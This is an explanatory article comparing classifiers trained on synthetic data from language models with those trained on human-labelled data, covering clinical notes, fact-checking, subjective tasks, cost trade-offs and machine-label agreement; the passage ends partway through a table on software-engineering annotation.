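# Synthetic and Human-Labelled Training Data: When Text Generated by Language Models Is Good Enough, and When It Is Not

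## What is compared, and what counts as a match

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as complaints and compliments. Most classifiers learn from a training set, a collection of texts each paired with its correct category, or label. For decades, people supplied the labels. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, labelled film reviews and news stories, while doctors or lawyers labelled texts that required their expertise. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can now label texts for a small fraction of the price, and they can also write the texts. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) defines synthetic data as data that an algorithm generates to mimic real data, and lists low cost, unlimited scale and patient privacy among its advantages. Researchers have published conflicting conclusions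 about how well synthetic data works, partly because they compare different things.

### Three ways to make a training set

Suppose a hospital wants to find out from doctors' notes which of its patients smoke. *i2b2 First Shared-Task on Natural Language Challenges for Clinical Data* (Uzuner, Szolovits and Kohane) announced a 2006 competition on this task, using discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Each summary belongs to one of five categories: past smoker (stopped at least a year ago), current smoker, smoker (the record does not show which of the two), non-smoker, and unknown (the record does not mention smoking). The public dataset has 502 summaries, 398 for training and 104 for testing, according to *Clinical trial cohort selection using Large Language Models on n2c2 Challenges* (Tai and Tannier, 2025).

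The organisers made their training set the traditional way, from human-labelled examples. Two lung specialists read each real summary and chose a category, and another specialist gave an opinion when they disagreed. The organisers dropped any record that still had no majority.

To get machine labels on human texts, a hospital could instead give a language model the same real summaries and the category definitions, then keep the model's answers as labels.

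Alternatively, it could provide no summaries. The language model then receives a category, such as "past smoker", and writes a discharge summary to fit, so the label exists before the text. Summaries written this way are synthetic examples. The prompt may contain only a description of the task (zero-shot generation) or a few real examples to imitate (few-shot generation). The language model that makes the training data is called the generator, whether it labels existing text or writes new text.

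*Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) describes all three kinds of set for another medical task, finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in patient records. Its "gold" set holds 16,194 sentences that medical professionals labelled in the notes of 76 US veterans. For the "silver" set, Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, labelled sentences from a public collection of intensive-care records. GPT-4 wrote the "bronze" set from the annotation guidelines alone.

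### Why train a small model at all

Researchers use the training set to train a student model, which is usually much smaller than the generator. Many students are encoder models of the BERT family, which assign categories or tags to text but do not write it. The student has usually already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. The researchers then fine-tune it, which means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs agree with the labels.

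A hospital could instead give each note directly to the large model. Asking a model to do a task from instructions alone is called zero-shot prompting, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt makes it few-shot prompting. Neither changes the model's weights.

Running cost is one reason to train a student anyway. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared three encoder models, fine-tuned on full human-labelled training sets, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under zero-shot and few-shot prompting. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, a million requests cost $6 to $10 with the encoders and $276 to $1,272 with the large models. The encoders typically answered in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, against 0.3 to 1.4 seconds for the large models. The best encoder was also more accurate, scoring 94.6 against 91.4. On the IMDB film reviews,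 however, Claude beat the best encoder by 96.5 to 94.8. Newer models may well widen that lead, but the case for the encoders also rested on cost and speed.

Savings of this size depend on how costs are calculated. Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, trained BERT-type student models to find diseases, medications and symptoms in medical text. They report a student 4 to 12 times faster than the large models and up to 101 times cheaper. The figure of 101 is based on a rental price of $4.74 an hour for the student's hardware, but the paper's methods section gives $28. At $28, the student would be about 17 times cheaper than o1-mini, the most expensive large model compared, and would cost more per note than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

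Privacy is often the stronger reason. The terms of use for the smoking dataset forbid passing the records to anyone else, so Tai and Tannier used only models that they could run on their own computers. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) faced the same constraint with dental notes in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*. They prompted small generative models inside the institution, which hospitals can do instead of training an encoder. The two machine-made kinds of training set also differ in privacy. If an outside company runs the generator, the hospital must send it real notes to get machine labels, but not to get synthetic examples written from guidelines.

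### How the student is scored

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, found that most evaluations of synthetic datasets measure only how well a model performs after training on them, rather than assessing the data directly. In the usual experiment, researchers train one copy of a student model on each of two training sets and test both copies on the same texts.

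Take the category "current smoker", which has 11 notes in the 104-note test set, and suppose that a student applies the label to 10 notes and is right about 8. Precision is the share of its "current smoker" answers that are correct, 8/10 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the true current smokers that it found, 8/11 = 0.73. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.73 / (0.80 + 0.73) ≈ 0.76

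A student can reach high precision by answering only when the case is obvious, or high recall by calling everyone a smoker. F1 is low if either one is low.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. In the smoking test set, 63 of the 104 notes are "unknown". A program that answers "unknown" every time would be right on 61% of notes, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.15, because its F1 would be 0.75 for "unknown" and zero for the other four categories. Equal weighting also makes macro-F1 unstable when a category has few notes. The category "smoker" has three test notes. If a student finds two of them instead of one, with no false alarms, its macro-F1 rises by six points.

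Tai and Tannier's results show why one score is not enough. With few-shot prompts, the open models Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B tied on macro-F1 at 0.703, but Vicuna led on micro-F1, 0.865 to 0.827. Micro-F1 here equals the share of notes classified correctly, so Vicuna classified 90 of the 104 notes correctly and Mistral 86. The best system from the 2006 competition beat both models, with a macro-F1 of 0.760 and a micro-F1 of 0.900. But with only 104 notes, the margin of error on a share near 0.87 is about six percentage points either way.

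### Wrong labels and unfamiliar texts

Training data made by a language model can fail because its labels are wrong or because its texts differ from the ones the student model will process.

Wrong labels in a training set are called label noise. Some errors are random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box, while others repeat across similar examples. For instance, the smoking guidelines count people exposed only to secondhand smoke as non-smokers, and a language model that missed this rule might label every such patient a smoker. A student model can average out random errors if it sees enough examples, but it will learn a repeated error as if it were part of the task.

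Human labels are noisy too. Uzuner and colleagues reported a kappa of about 0.60 for agreement between their specialists, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Automated Detection of Substance-Use Status and Related Information from Clinical Text* gives 0.84 for the same competition's data. The lower figure covers all 1,000 records the doctors read, including those later dropped, which may explain some of the gap. In Denmark, *Identification of patients' smoking status using an explainable AI approach* compared hand-made labels with a national lung cancer registry. The labels agreed for 97% of the patients the registry listed as smokers and 83% of those it listed as non-smokers.

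Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a student model was trained on and the texts it is used on. Real discharge summaries are long and untidy. Those in the smoking dataset average 874 words, according to *Domain-specific long text classification from sparse relevant information* (2024), and the phrase that indicates smoking status, if there is one, varies from report to report. The keyword list that *A Deep Representation Empowered Distant Supervision Paradigm for Clinical Information Extraction* (2018) used on Mayo Clinic notes includes "tob" and "cigs". A generator asked for a report on a past smoker might write "The patient is a former smoker who quit in 2015" every time. The labels would be correct, but the student would have no training on phrases like "tob: remote".

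The Alzheimer's datasets show such a shift. GPT-4's sentences were about as long as the real ones on average, but their length varied far less, with a standard deviation of 4.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 12.7. Cognitive impairment made up 39% of the experts' examples and 17% of GPT-4's. In one generated story, a man received his Alzheimer's diagnosis in an emergency department, which the researchers call unlikely in practice. Real text can show a shift too. Of the machine-labelled intensive-care sentences, 36% concerned physiological changes, against 8% in the veterans' notes.

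Shift can also give the student a shortcut. In *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write yes-or-no questions about short passages. Many of the questions contained words such as "only" or "not", which were a hint that the answer was no, so a student could learn to spot the word and ignore the passage. After GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions, the F1 of a student trained on one version of the data rose from 0.19 to 0.77. The hint words probably don't explain all of this gain, since rephrasing only cut the number of questions containing them in that version from 230 to 208.

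### Three meanings of "matches"

The strictest standard is that a model trained on synthetic examples should score as well as one trained on the same number of human-labelled examples, such as a thousand of each. This standard suits a scientist comparing the two kinds of data because it isolates the value of each example.

For a manager with a fixed budget, synthetic data counts as a match if a model trained on it scores as well as one trained on human-labelled data that cost the same. Synthetic examples are cheaper, so the synthetic set may be many times larger.

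The third standard applies when human labels are unavailable because the experts have no time or the law bars access to the records. There is then no model trained on human labels to compare the student with, so the student only needs to score well enough to be useful.

The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the three can give different results for the same dataset. An expert label costs $5 and a synthetic note costs 5 cents.

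| What the hospital uses | Cost of the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on 10,000 synthetic notes | $500 | 0.70 |
| Student trained on 10,000 expert-labelled notes | $50,000 | 0.85 |
| Student trained on 100 expert-labelled notes | $500 | 0.62 |
| Large model, zero-shot prompting | none | 0.74 |

The synthetic set scores 15 points below the human-labelled set when the two are the same size, but 8 points above it when they cost the same. For a hospital with no labelled notes, whether the synthetic set is good enough depends on the use. A score of 0.70 might do for a rough count of smokers but be far too low for deciding who enters a drug trial. If the hospital is allowed to run the large model on its notes, it has little reason to train this student model unless speed or running cost matters.

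Published comparisons do not always match the two datasets on size or cost. Nadăs and colleagues cite an experiment from the GPT-3 era on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A classifier trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences reached 88% accuracy, and one trained on 6,000 synthetic sentences reached 76%. The synthetic set clearly falls short at equal size, since even twice as many sentences gave lower accuracy. But it cost about a tenth as much, and it is unclear from these figures how a larger synthetic set would have performed at equal cost.

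The largest gap that still counts as a match is a separate choice. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), models trained only on synthetic reports to tag findings in radiology reports typically came within one or two F1 points of models trained on expert data. Most people would call that a match. But the generator worked from a pool of real reports, so the result is weaker evidence that synthetic data would work as well for a hospital that has none.

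### Real test notes and a prompting baseline

The student's test set should consist of real texts with human labels, whatever the student was trained on. A synthetic test set contains the generator's patterns, so a student that has learned those patterns will score higher on it than on real texts.

The clearest numbers come from images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained the same image classifier on pictures from different generators. When trained on Flux-dev pictures, the classifier scored 95.5% on new Flux-dev pictures but only 19.3% on real photographs, compared with 73.0% when trained on real photographs. Someone choosing a generator by scores on synthetic pictures would also have chosen the wrong one. Training on pictures from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave only 79.6% on new pictures from that generator but 45.5% on real photographs, the highest real-photograph score for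 any generator in the comparison.

The problem can be subtler with text. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. Most of the questions followed the original guidelines (73% for one test, 89% for the other), and language researchers generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones. Yet the models tested scored higher on the generated versions than on the human-written ones, and their ranking changed.

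Synthetic test data may still be a useful supplement to real data. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) argues that it can improve the estimate of a model's error when labelled test examples are scarce, as when there are only three "smoker" notes. The estimate also needs some real labels, so even a hospital that trains without human labels needs experts to label a test set.

Those labels need checking as well. Two medical students reviewed a sample of the false alarms raised by Vedula and colleagues' best models and judged that the official label was wrong in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Such errors lower every student model's score. They may also favour the student model trained on human labels, which can learn the annotators' habits along with the task.

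Every study should also report how well a large model does when prompted directly, at least zero-shot. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether the student was worth training. Li and colleagues made this comparison on six tasks with GPT-3.5, which also wrote the students' training data. Prompted directly, GPT-3.5 beat the students on four tasks, including film-review sentiment (0.96 to 0.85) and the yes-or-no questions (0.87 to 0.64). The students did better on the other two, including RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where they scored 0.57 to GPT-3.5's 0.35. Giving the same answer to every RTE question would score about 0.33, so GPT-3.5's low score may be due more to the researchers' simple prompt than to the model.

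On Vedula and colleagues' disease task, the prompted large model scored 0.82, a student model trained on machine labels scored 0.84, and one trained on human labels scored 0.89. On the symptom task, the prompted model scored 0.73 and the student trained on machine labels scored 0.68. There were too few human labels for symptoms to train a student on them.

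## Experiments that replace human examples with synthetic ones

Researchers test whether synthetic examples are as useful as human-labelled ones by swapping one kind for the other while keeping the training set the same size. In nearly all of these experiments, the human-labelled set produces the better student model. The gap ranges from one or two points to more than forty, depending on the task and on how much human material the generator was given.

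### Fact-checking and question answering

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones, so their results show how performance changes as the synthetic share grows. They used eight English datasets in which every example includes a passage of text. In four (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY), the task is to decide whether the passage supports a claim. In the other four (ROPES, CoQA, QAConv and FairyTaleQA), the task is to answer a question about the passage. The passages include scientific abstracts, news stories, business emails and children's tales.

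The generator was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2023. For each human example, it received the same passage and wrote a new claim and label, or a new question and answer. Each prompt also included three solved examples drawn at random from the human training set. When GPT-3.5 chose the labels itself, about 90% of its claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets, so the researchers told it which label to write for. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% synthetic data, and tested it on human-written examples.

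Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered scores only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered them a lot. The table gives the question-answering scores in BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the human answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | All human | 50% synthetic | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
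| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

These curves are bumpy. The 90% mixture beat the all-human set on ROPES and the 50% mixture on CoQA, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The drop at the end of the curves is harder to dismiss as noise, since it appears on all four datasets and on most of the fact-checking ones.

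Ashok and May then examined that end of the curve, using 5,000 training examples per dataset (500 for SciFact). Replacing 125 of the 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones raised BLEU from 19 to 38 on CoQA, from 60 to 69 on ROPES, from 28 to 37 on FairyTaleQA and from 35 to 37 on QAConv, averaged over three runs. Part of this gain may come from style, because GPT-3.5's answers tended to be longer than human ones, and BLEU scores are lower for correct answers that are wordier than the reference. But the 125 examples also helped on the fact-checking datasets, where scores depend only on whether the label is correct.

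As of 2024, better generators did not remove the drop in performance between 95% and 100% synthetic data. It also appeared when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, and when GPT-3.5 was prompted to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). Other student models, from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, showed the same drop. With training sets of 3,000 examples, 75 human examples were enough to help. With sets of 1,000, the results were noisier, and in a minority of cases the human examples brought no gain. Fact-checking data in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian showed the same general pattern, but the steep fall began at a different share of synthetic data in each language.

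The human training and test examples come from the same dataset, so they may share quirks that have nothing to do with the task. If annotators tended to put certain words in false claims, for example, a student trained on their examples would pick up that pattern and score well on their test set. To check for this, Ashok and May trained on two fact-checking datasets and tested on a third that was not used in training.

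| Test set | All human | 75% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 70.0 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| FEVER | 83.0 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| SciFact | 71.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

The human examples kept an advantage of roughly six to seven points of accuracy, so shared quirks cannot explain the whole gap. But the steep fall at the end disappeared, and going from 75% to 100% synthetic data lowered accuracy by between half a point and three points. Ashok and May conclude that a small amount of human data has its outsized effect when it comes from the same dataset as the test. A hospital that wants this benefit would therefore probably do better to label a hundred or so of its own notes than to borrow a hundred from a public collection.

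### How many synthetic examples equal 200 human ones

Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate, the number of extra synthetic examples that give the same improvement as one human-labelled example. They first trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

y = a0 + a1 log(x)

Here x is the number of synthetic examples, y is the student's score, and a0 and a1 are constants that the fit determines. On such a curve every doubling of the data adds the same number of points. They then took synthetic sets of 1,000, 2,000 and so on, added 200 human examples to each, and recorded the new score, y\*. Solving the equation for x gives the size of the purely synthetic set that would reach the same score:

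x\* = exp((y\* − a0) / a1)

Subtracting the synthetic examples already in the set leaves the number of extra ones that the 200 human examples were worth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a0 is 40 and a1 is 4. A student trained on 5,000 synthetic examples then scores about 74. If adding 200 human examples raises the score to 77, x\* is exp(37/4), or about 10,400. The human examples are therefore worth about 5,400 synthetic ones, an exchange rate of 27. If they raise the score to 80 instead, they are worth about 17,000, a rate of 85. The three extra points roughly triple the exchange rate because x\* grows exponentially with the score.

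Ashok and May ran this experiment on four datasets and obtained the estimates below. The last column is the median divided by 200.

| Dataset | Mean | Median | Middle half of estimates | Exchange rate at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 | 85 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 | 30 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 | 185 |
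| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 | 1.2 |

The WANLI figures are the steadiest, with a mean close to the median. The FairyTaleQA mean should not be taken literally. When extra synthetic data barely improves the score, a1 is small, and dividing by a small number inside an exponential produces enormous values. In the invented example, cutting a1 from 4 to 1 with the same starting score of 74 would raise the 5,400 to about 89,000. The formula also assumes that the curve keeps rising forever, far beyond the data sizes the researchers fitted it to. Ashok and May suggest a simpler reading, that human data may take a student to a level that synthetic data of this kind would never reach.

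On FEVER, by contrast, scores level off early. After that, neither kind of data helps, and a result slightly below the fitted curve converts to a negative number of examples. Before that point, adding 200 human examples to 3,000 synthetic ones gave 89.25% accuracy. Matching that took at least 2,000 more synthetic examples, or about 10 for each human one. The exchange rate between human and synthetic examples therefore depends on the task and on how much data the student already has, and it is useful for decisions only alongside the price of each kind of example.

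### Tasks on which people disagree

Whether a passage supports a claim is a fairly definite question. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, studied what happens when the categories are a matter of opinion. They paid 54 crowdworkers to judge which classification task in a pair was more objective, and used the answers to rank ten tasks. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 examples per category with zero-shot prompts and another 3,000 with few-shot prompts. They cut the larger of the real and synthetic sets to the size of the smaller and trained two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows BERT's macro-F1 on seven of the tasks, from least to most subjective.

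| Task | Human-labelled | Synthetic, few-shot | Synthetic, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 91.5 | 89.3 |
| Relations between entities | 98.6 | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| Film-review sentiment | 87.6 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 63.6 | 51.1 |
| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2 | 70.6 | 48.2 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 86.9 | 56.0 |

When trained on zero-shot synthetic data instead of real data, BERT scored an average of 5.5 points lower on the four least subjective tasks and 27.4 points lower on the six most subjective. Adding real examples to the prompt reduced these gaps to about 4 and 11 points. Within tasks, too, models trained on zero-shot data were usually more accurate on texts whose labels annotators agreed on, and this link was weaker for models trained on real data.

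Subjectivity may not be the cause, though. When crowdworkers labelled a sample of the humour texts, their agreement was barely above chance (0.06 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), yet the student trained on the original data scored 97. A model would probably not score that high if the labels were purely a matter of taste. More likely, the humorous and serious texts in this dataset also differ in some regular way, such as style or origin, which a student can learn from real examples but a generator cannot infer from the word "humorous" alone. That would also explain why a few real examples in the prompt recovered 31 points. The sarcasm results are similar, with an alpha of 0.01 and a score of 89.9 for the student trained on real headlines. For the sarcasm and financial tasks, Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary knowledge of politics and finance.

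Synthetic data beat human data on only one task, irony in tweets. It won by 9 points, and only when the prompt included real examples. The researchers suggest that writing ironic tweets suits a language model because it is a creative task with few formal rules, but they did not test this.

### Rare categories

In *The Parrot Dilemma* (2023), Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues compared human and synthetic training data on ten tasks from computational social science, such as detecting empathy, condescension or hyperbole. They kept 10% of each human training set, at most 500 examples, and added either the remaining human examples or synthetic ones. GPT-4 or Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, wrote nine synthetic variations on each example in the 10%. The researchers trained a small encoder model with 110 million parameters on the resulting data.

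The finished synthetic sets were thus about 90% synthetic. Ashok and May found little loss at that share, but here the loss was often large. With GPT-4 as generator, macro-F1 fell from 83.9 to 73.0 on condescension, from 77.6 to 57.0 on offensive language in Danish, and from 48.6 to 40.9 on how intimate a question is. The results probably differ because GPT-3.5 had a fresh passage for every example in the fact-checking study, whereas all the synthetic texts in this study were variations on a few hundred originals.

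Synthetic data did better on tasks with many categories, some of them rare. On a task with 13 emotions, the human-labelled set gave a macro-F1 of 14.5, GPT-4's set 15.8 and Llama 2's set 19.1. On nine "social dimensions" of conversation, such as trust, conflict and power, the scores were 25.5, 30.0 and 30.4, in the same order. An annotator may have to read hundreds of posts to find one example of a rare emotion, while a generator can write as many as needed.

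But the synthetic sets were balanced and the human ones were not, because before generating text the researchers repeated examples from the rare categories until all categories were the same size. Balanced training data tends to raise macro-F1, so repeating the rare human examples, without any synthetic text, might have produced some of the same gain. The scores are also too low for most uses, and on the social dimensions GPT-4 did as well (30.4) when prompted to classify the texts itself.

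GPT-4's synthetic sets also gave higher scores than the human examples on politeness (89.7 to 82.7) and on judging whether two arguments take the same side (64.4 to 34.6). Neither result is strong evidence, because both datasets are small and the paper prints the prompt for the intimacy task in place of the one for the second task.

### Classification studies since 2024

A small set of human examples also helped in ordinary text classification. Li, Bonatti and colleagues added 100 real examples to 1,000 written by GPT-3.5. Scores averaged over five prompting methods rose on all six tasks, for example from 0.60 to 0.74 on news topics, from 0.40 to 0.57 on emotions in tweets, and from 0.85 to 0.87 on film-review sentiment. Three of the five methods had already shown GPT-3.5 examples from the same 100, but training the classifier on them directly still added information that the synthetic text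 lacked. On almost all tasks, real data alone did better than a mixture of the same size.

Synthetic data seems to be particularly weak for fine distinctions between categories. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) tested four tasks in eight languages. They took a third of their synthetic data from GPT-4 and the rest from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The prompts named the category and the kind of text but gave no examples. Two of the tasks classify the same voice-assistant commands, one into 18 broad scenarios and the other into 60 specific intents. The figures below are for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B student, averaged over the eight languages.

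| Task | Categories | Accuracy, human-labelled | Accuracy, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 60% | 53% |
| Scenario of a command | 18 | 90% | 76% |
| Intent of a command | 60 | 86% | 58% |

Both tasks also used the same synthetic commands, so differences in the text cannot be why the loss doubled from 14 points to 28. Many of the 60 intents are similar, and a generator given only an intent's name is not given the dataset designers' rules for separating it from the others. Prompting GPT-4 directly gave 66% on the intents, better than the student.

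Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) found in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* that the gap also depends on the size of the training set. They had Llama 3 70B write examples in 11 languages, from English to Welsh and Telugu, for sentiment, topic and intent tasks, with 10 human examples in each prompt. They repeated every run 20 times. Up to about 100 training examples, an encoder model did about equally well whether it was trained on human-labelled or synthetic data. Beyond that, adding human-labelled examples kept improving the encoder, while the gains from adding synthetic ones levelled off. At 400 examples the gap was up to 10 percentage points in languages with less available text, and up to 5 in English and German. The exchange rate described above therefore starts near one and climbs. With the same generator and task, researchers would find a match if they stopped at 100 examples,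 but might find a wide gap if they continued to 10,000.

Pecher and colleagues made no special effort to vary the generated texts, and they say that doing so might narrow the gap. They also used a 2024 generator. The strongest generators in any of these equal-size comparisons were GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results reflect what generators from 2023 and 2024 could do. The gap may be smaller now, particularly where it came from missing knowledge. But even a stronger model needs examples or detailed guidelines to match where a particular group of annotators set the boundaries between labels.

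### Marking words instead of choosing a category

Such conventions matter even more when the student has to mark exact words in a text. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (Monfared, Flek and Karimi, 2026) uses reviews of laptops and restaurants. In a sentence such as "the soup was great but the service was slow", the student may have to find the things being reviewed ("soup" and "service"), judge the sentiment towards each, or both. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, wrote the synthetic reviews around terms taken from the real training data, then checked its own labels. The student was T5-Base, a small text-to-text model, and the scores are F1 averaged over four datasets.

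| Task | Human-labelled | Synthetic, same size | Synthetic, double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the sentiment towards a given term | 86.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Find the terms | 88.2 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Find the terms and judge each | 78.8 | 39.2 | 39.5 |

When synthetic data replaced human examples, performance held up fairly well on judging sentiment but not on finding the terms. To score on finding terms, a student model must mark the same words as the annotators, so it has to match their choice between "soup" and "udon soup", for example. Doubling the synthetic data made almost no difference. Monfared and colleagues also blame the style of the generated reviews, which were more literal, less sarcastic and less vague than real ones.

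The student in *RadAnnotate* also marks words, in chest X-ray reports, yet synthetic data produced the near-match described earlier, at equal dataset size. The generator, Mixtral-8x7B, had far more help. For every prompt, a search tool retrieved two or three similar reports from a collection of 425 that experts had already annotated. Qwen2.5-32B then corrected the labels, using three more expert-annotated reports as examples, so the experts' conventions entered the data twice. X-ray reports are also more formulaic than restaurant reviews, with stock phrases such as "no effusion".

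Synthetic data has done better in at least one equal-size comparison. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), small generative models learned more from synthetic question-answer pairs than from the same number of original ones, on every dataset tested. One dataset was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. There, pairing the original questions with the larger model's answers worked slightly better than using new questions and new answers, which suggests that the benefit came from the answers. Whether an answer to this puzzle is correct doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement, so the generator doesn't have to guess annotators' labelling conventions.

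### Price and leaked test sets

Comparisons of equal-sized datasets leave out price, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) criticises earlier work for this. But getting many synthetic examples for the price of one human example does not always help, as the restaurant reviews showed.

Comparing synthetic and human datasets of equal size can also overlook the work needed to make the synthetic one. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as it kept to match the size of human datasets for two grammar tasks. Synthetic data can also depend on existing human labels. Ashok and May drew the examples in their prompts from the whole human training set and knew the right proportion of true claims in advance. They point out that someone starting a new project might have only three examples and no idea of the proportion.

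Most of the test sets are public, so a generator may have been trained on them. It could then imitate a dataset's style, or even repeat some of its test questions, which would make the synthetic data look better than it is. FEVER and SciFact were well known before GPT-3.5 appeared. FACTIFY and FairyTaleQA came out after its training data ended, and Ashok and May saw the same general pattern on those, so leakage probably did not create their result. They could not rule out leakage for GPT-4, which may have been trained on all eight datasets. On private hospital notes, which no generator should have been trained on, the gap between human and synthetic data could be wider than these public tests suggest.

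## Experiments that keep the real texts and replace only the labels

If a student model loses accuracy when researchers replace whole examples, they cannot tell whether the generated texts or their labels caused the loss. To isolate the effect of the labels, they can train one copy of the student on human labels and another on machine labels for the same real texts. Any lasting gap in accuracy between the two copies comes from the labels.

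### One task with all three kinds of training set

Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, made both comparisons on one task. They worked with a company building software to detect cyberbullying on children's phones, where running a large model on every message would cost too much. Their real data came from WhatsApp groups in which Italian students acted out four bullying situations, and experts had marked the harmful messages. The researchers trained BERT on an English version of 1,314 of these messages, using either the experts' labels or labels from one of three large models. They also trained it on synthetic conversations that the large models wrote about the same four situations.

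BERT reached 81.5% accuracy with the experts' labels. The table gives the other results, all on 439 real messages. BERT's figures are averages over at least 45 training runs.

| Language model | Prompted directly | BERT, machine labels | BERT, synthetic, same size | BERT, synthetic, double size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 79.1% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.1% | 77.9% | 70.2% | 70.4% |
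| Grok 2 | 78.6% | 75.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

With Llama, replacing the labels lowered the score by 2.4 points, and replacing the texts as well lowered it by another 5.7. Replacing the texts also caused the larger drop with GPT-4o and Grok. A program that called every test message harmless would score 69.7%, because that share of the messages is harmless. Training on GPT-4o's synthetic conversations gave a score barely above that, and training on Grok's gave one far below it.

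Kazemi and colleagues also trained BERT on smaller amounts of expert-labelled data, which shows roughly how much expert-labelled data it takes to match the machine-made data. Training on half of the expert-labelled messages gave 79.4%, about the same as training on all the messages with Llama's labels. Training on a fifth of the expert-labelled messages gave 73.7%, about the same as training on a full-size synthetic set from Llama.

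GPT-4o agreed with the experts more often than Llama did, but the student model trained on Llama's labels performed better. The researchers did not find out why. GPT-4o may have made fewer but more regular mistakes, which are easier for a student to learn.

### How closely machine labels match people's

Much of the early optimism about machine labels came from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, with labels such as a text's topic or its stance on a US internet law. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5-Turbo, was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the crowdworkers' price.

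Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers, not experts. They measured accuracy against the labels of trained political science students, and only on texts where two of those students agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. They did not train a model on ChatGPT's labels. ChatGPT's accuracy was also modest in absolute terms, between 59% and 83% on the tasks of judging whether a text was relevant. At a low randomness setting, it gave the same label twice for 97% of texts, so it must have repeated most of its mistakes.

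Technical labels are a harder test. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, took ten labelling tasks from earlier software studies and gave language models the instructions the human raters had received, plus three or four solved examples. The table shows average agreement on eight of the tasks, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. The models are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

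| What the rater judges | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two functions have the same goal | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Whether they perform the same operations | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Whether they have the same effects | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Whether a variable's name fits its value | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Whether a summary of some code is accurate | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Whether two summaries are similar | 0.64 | 0.44 |
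| Whether a sentence states a cause and effect | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Whether a code change fixed a reported warning | 0.80 | 0.15 |

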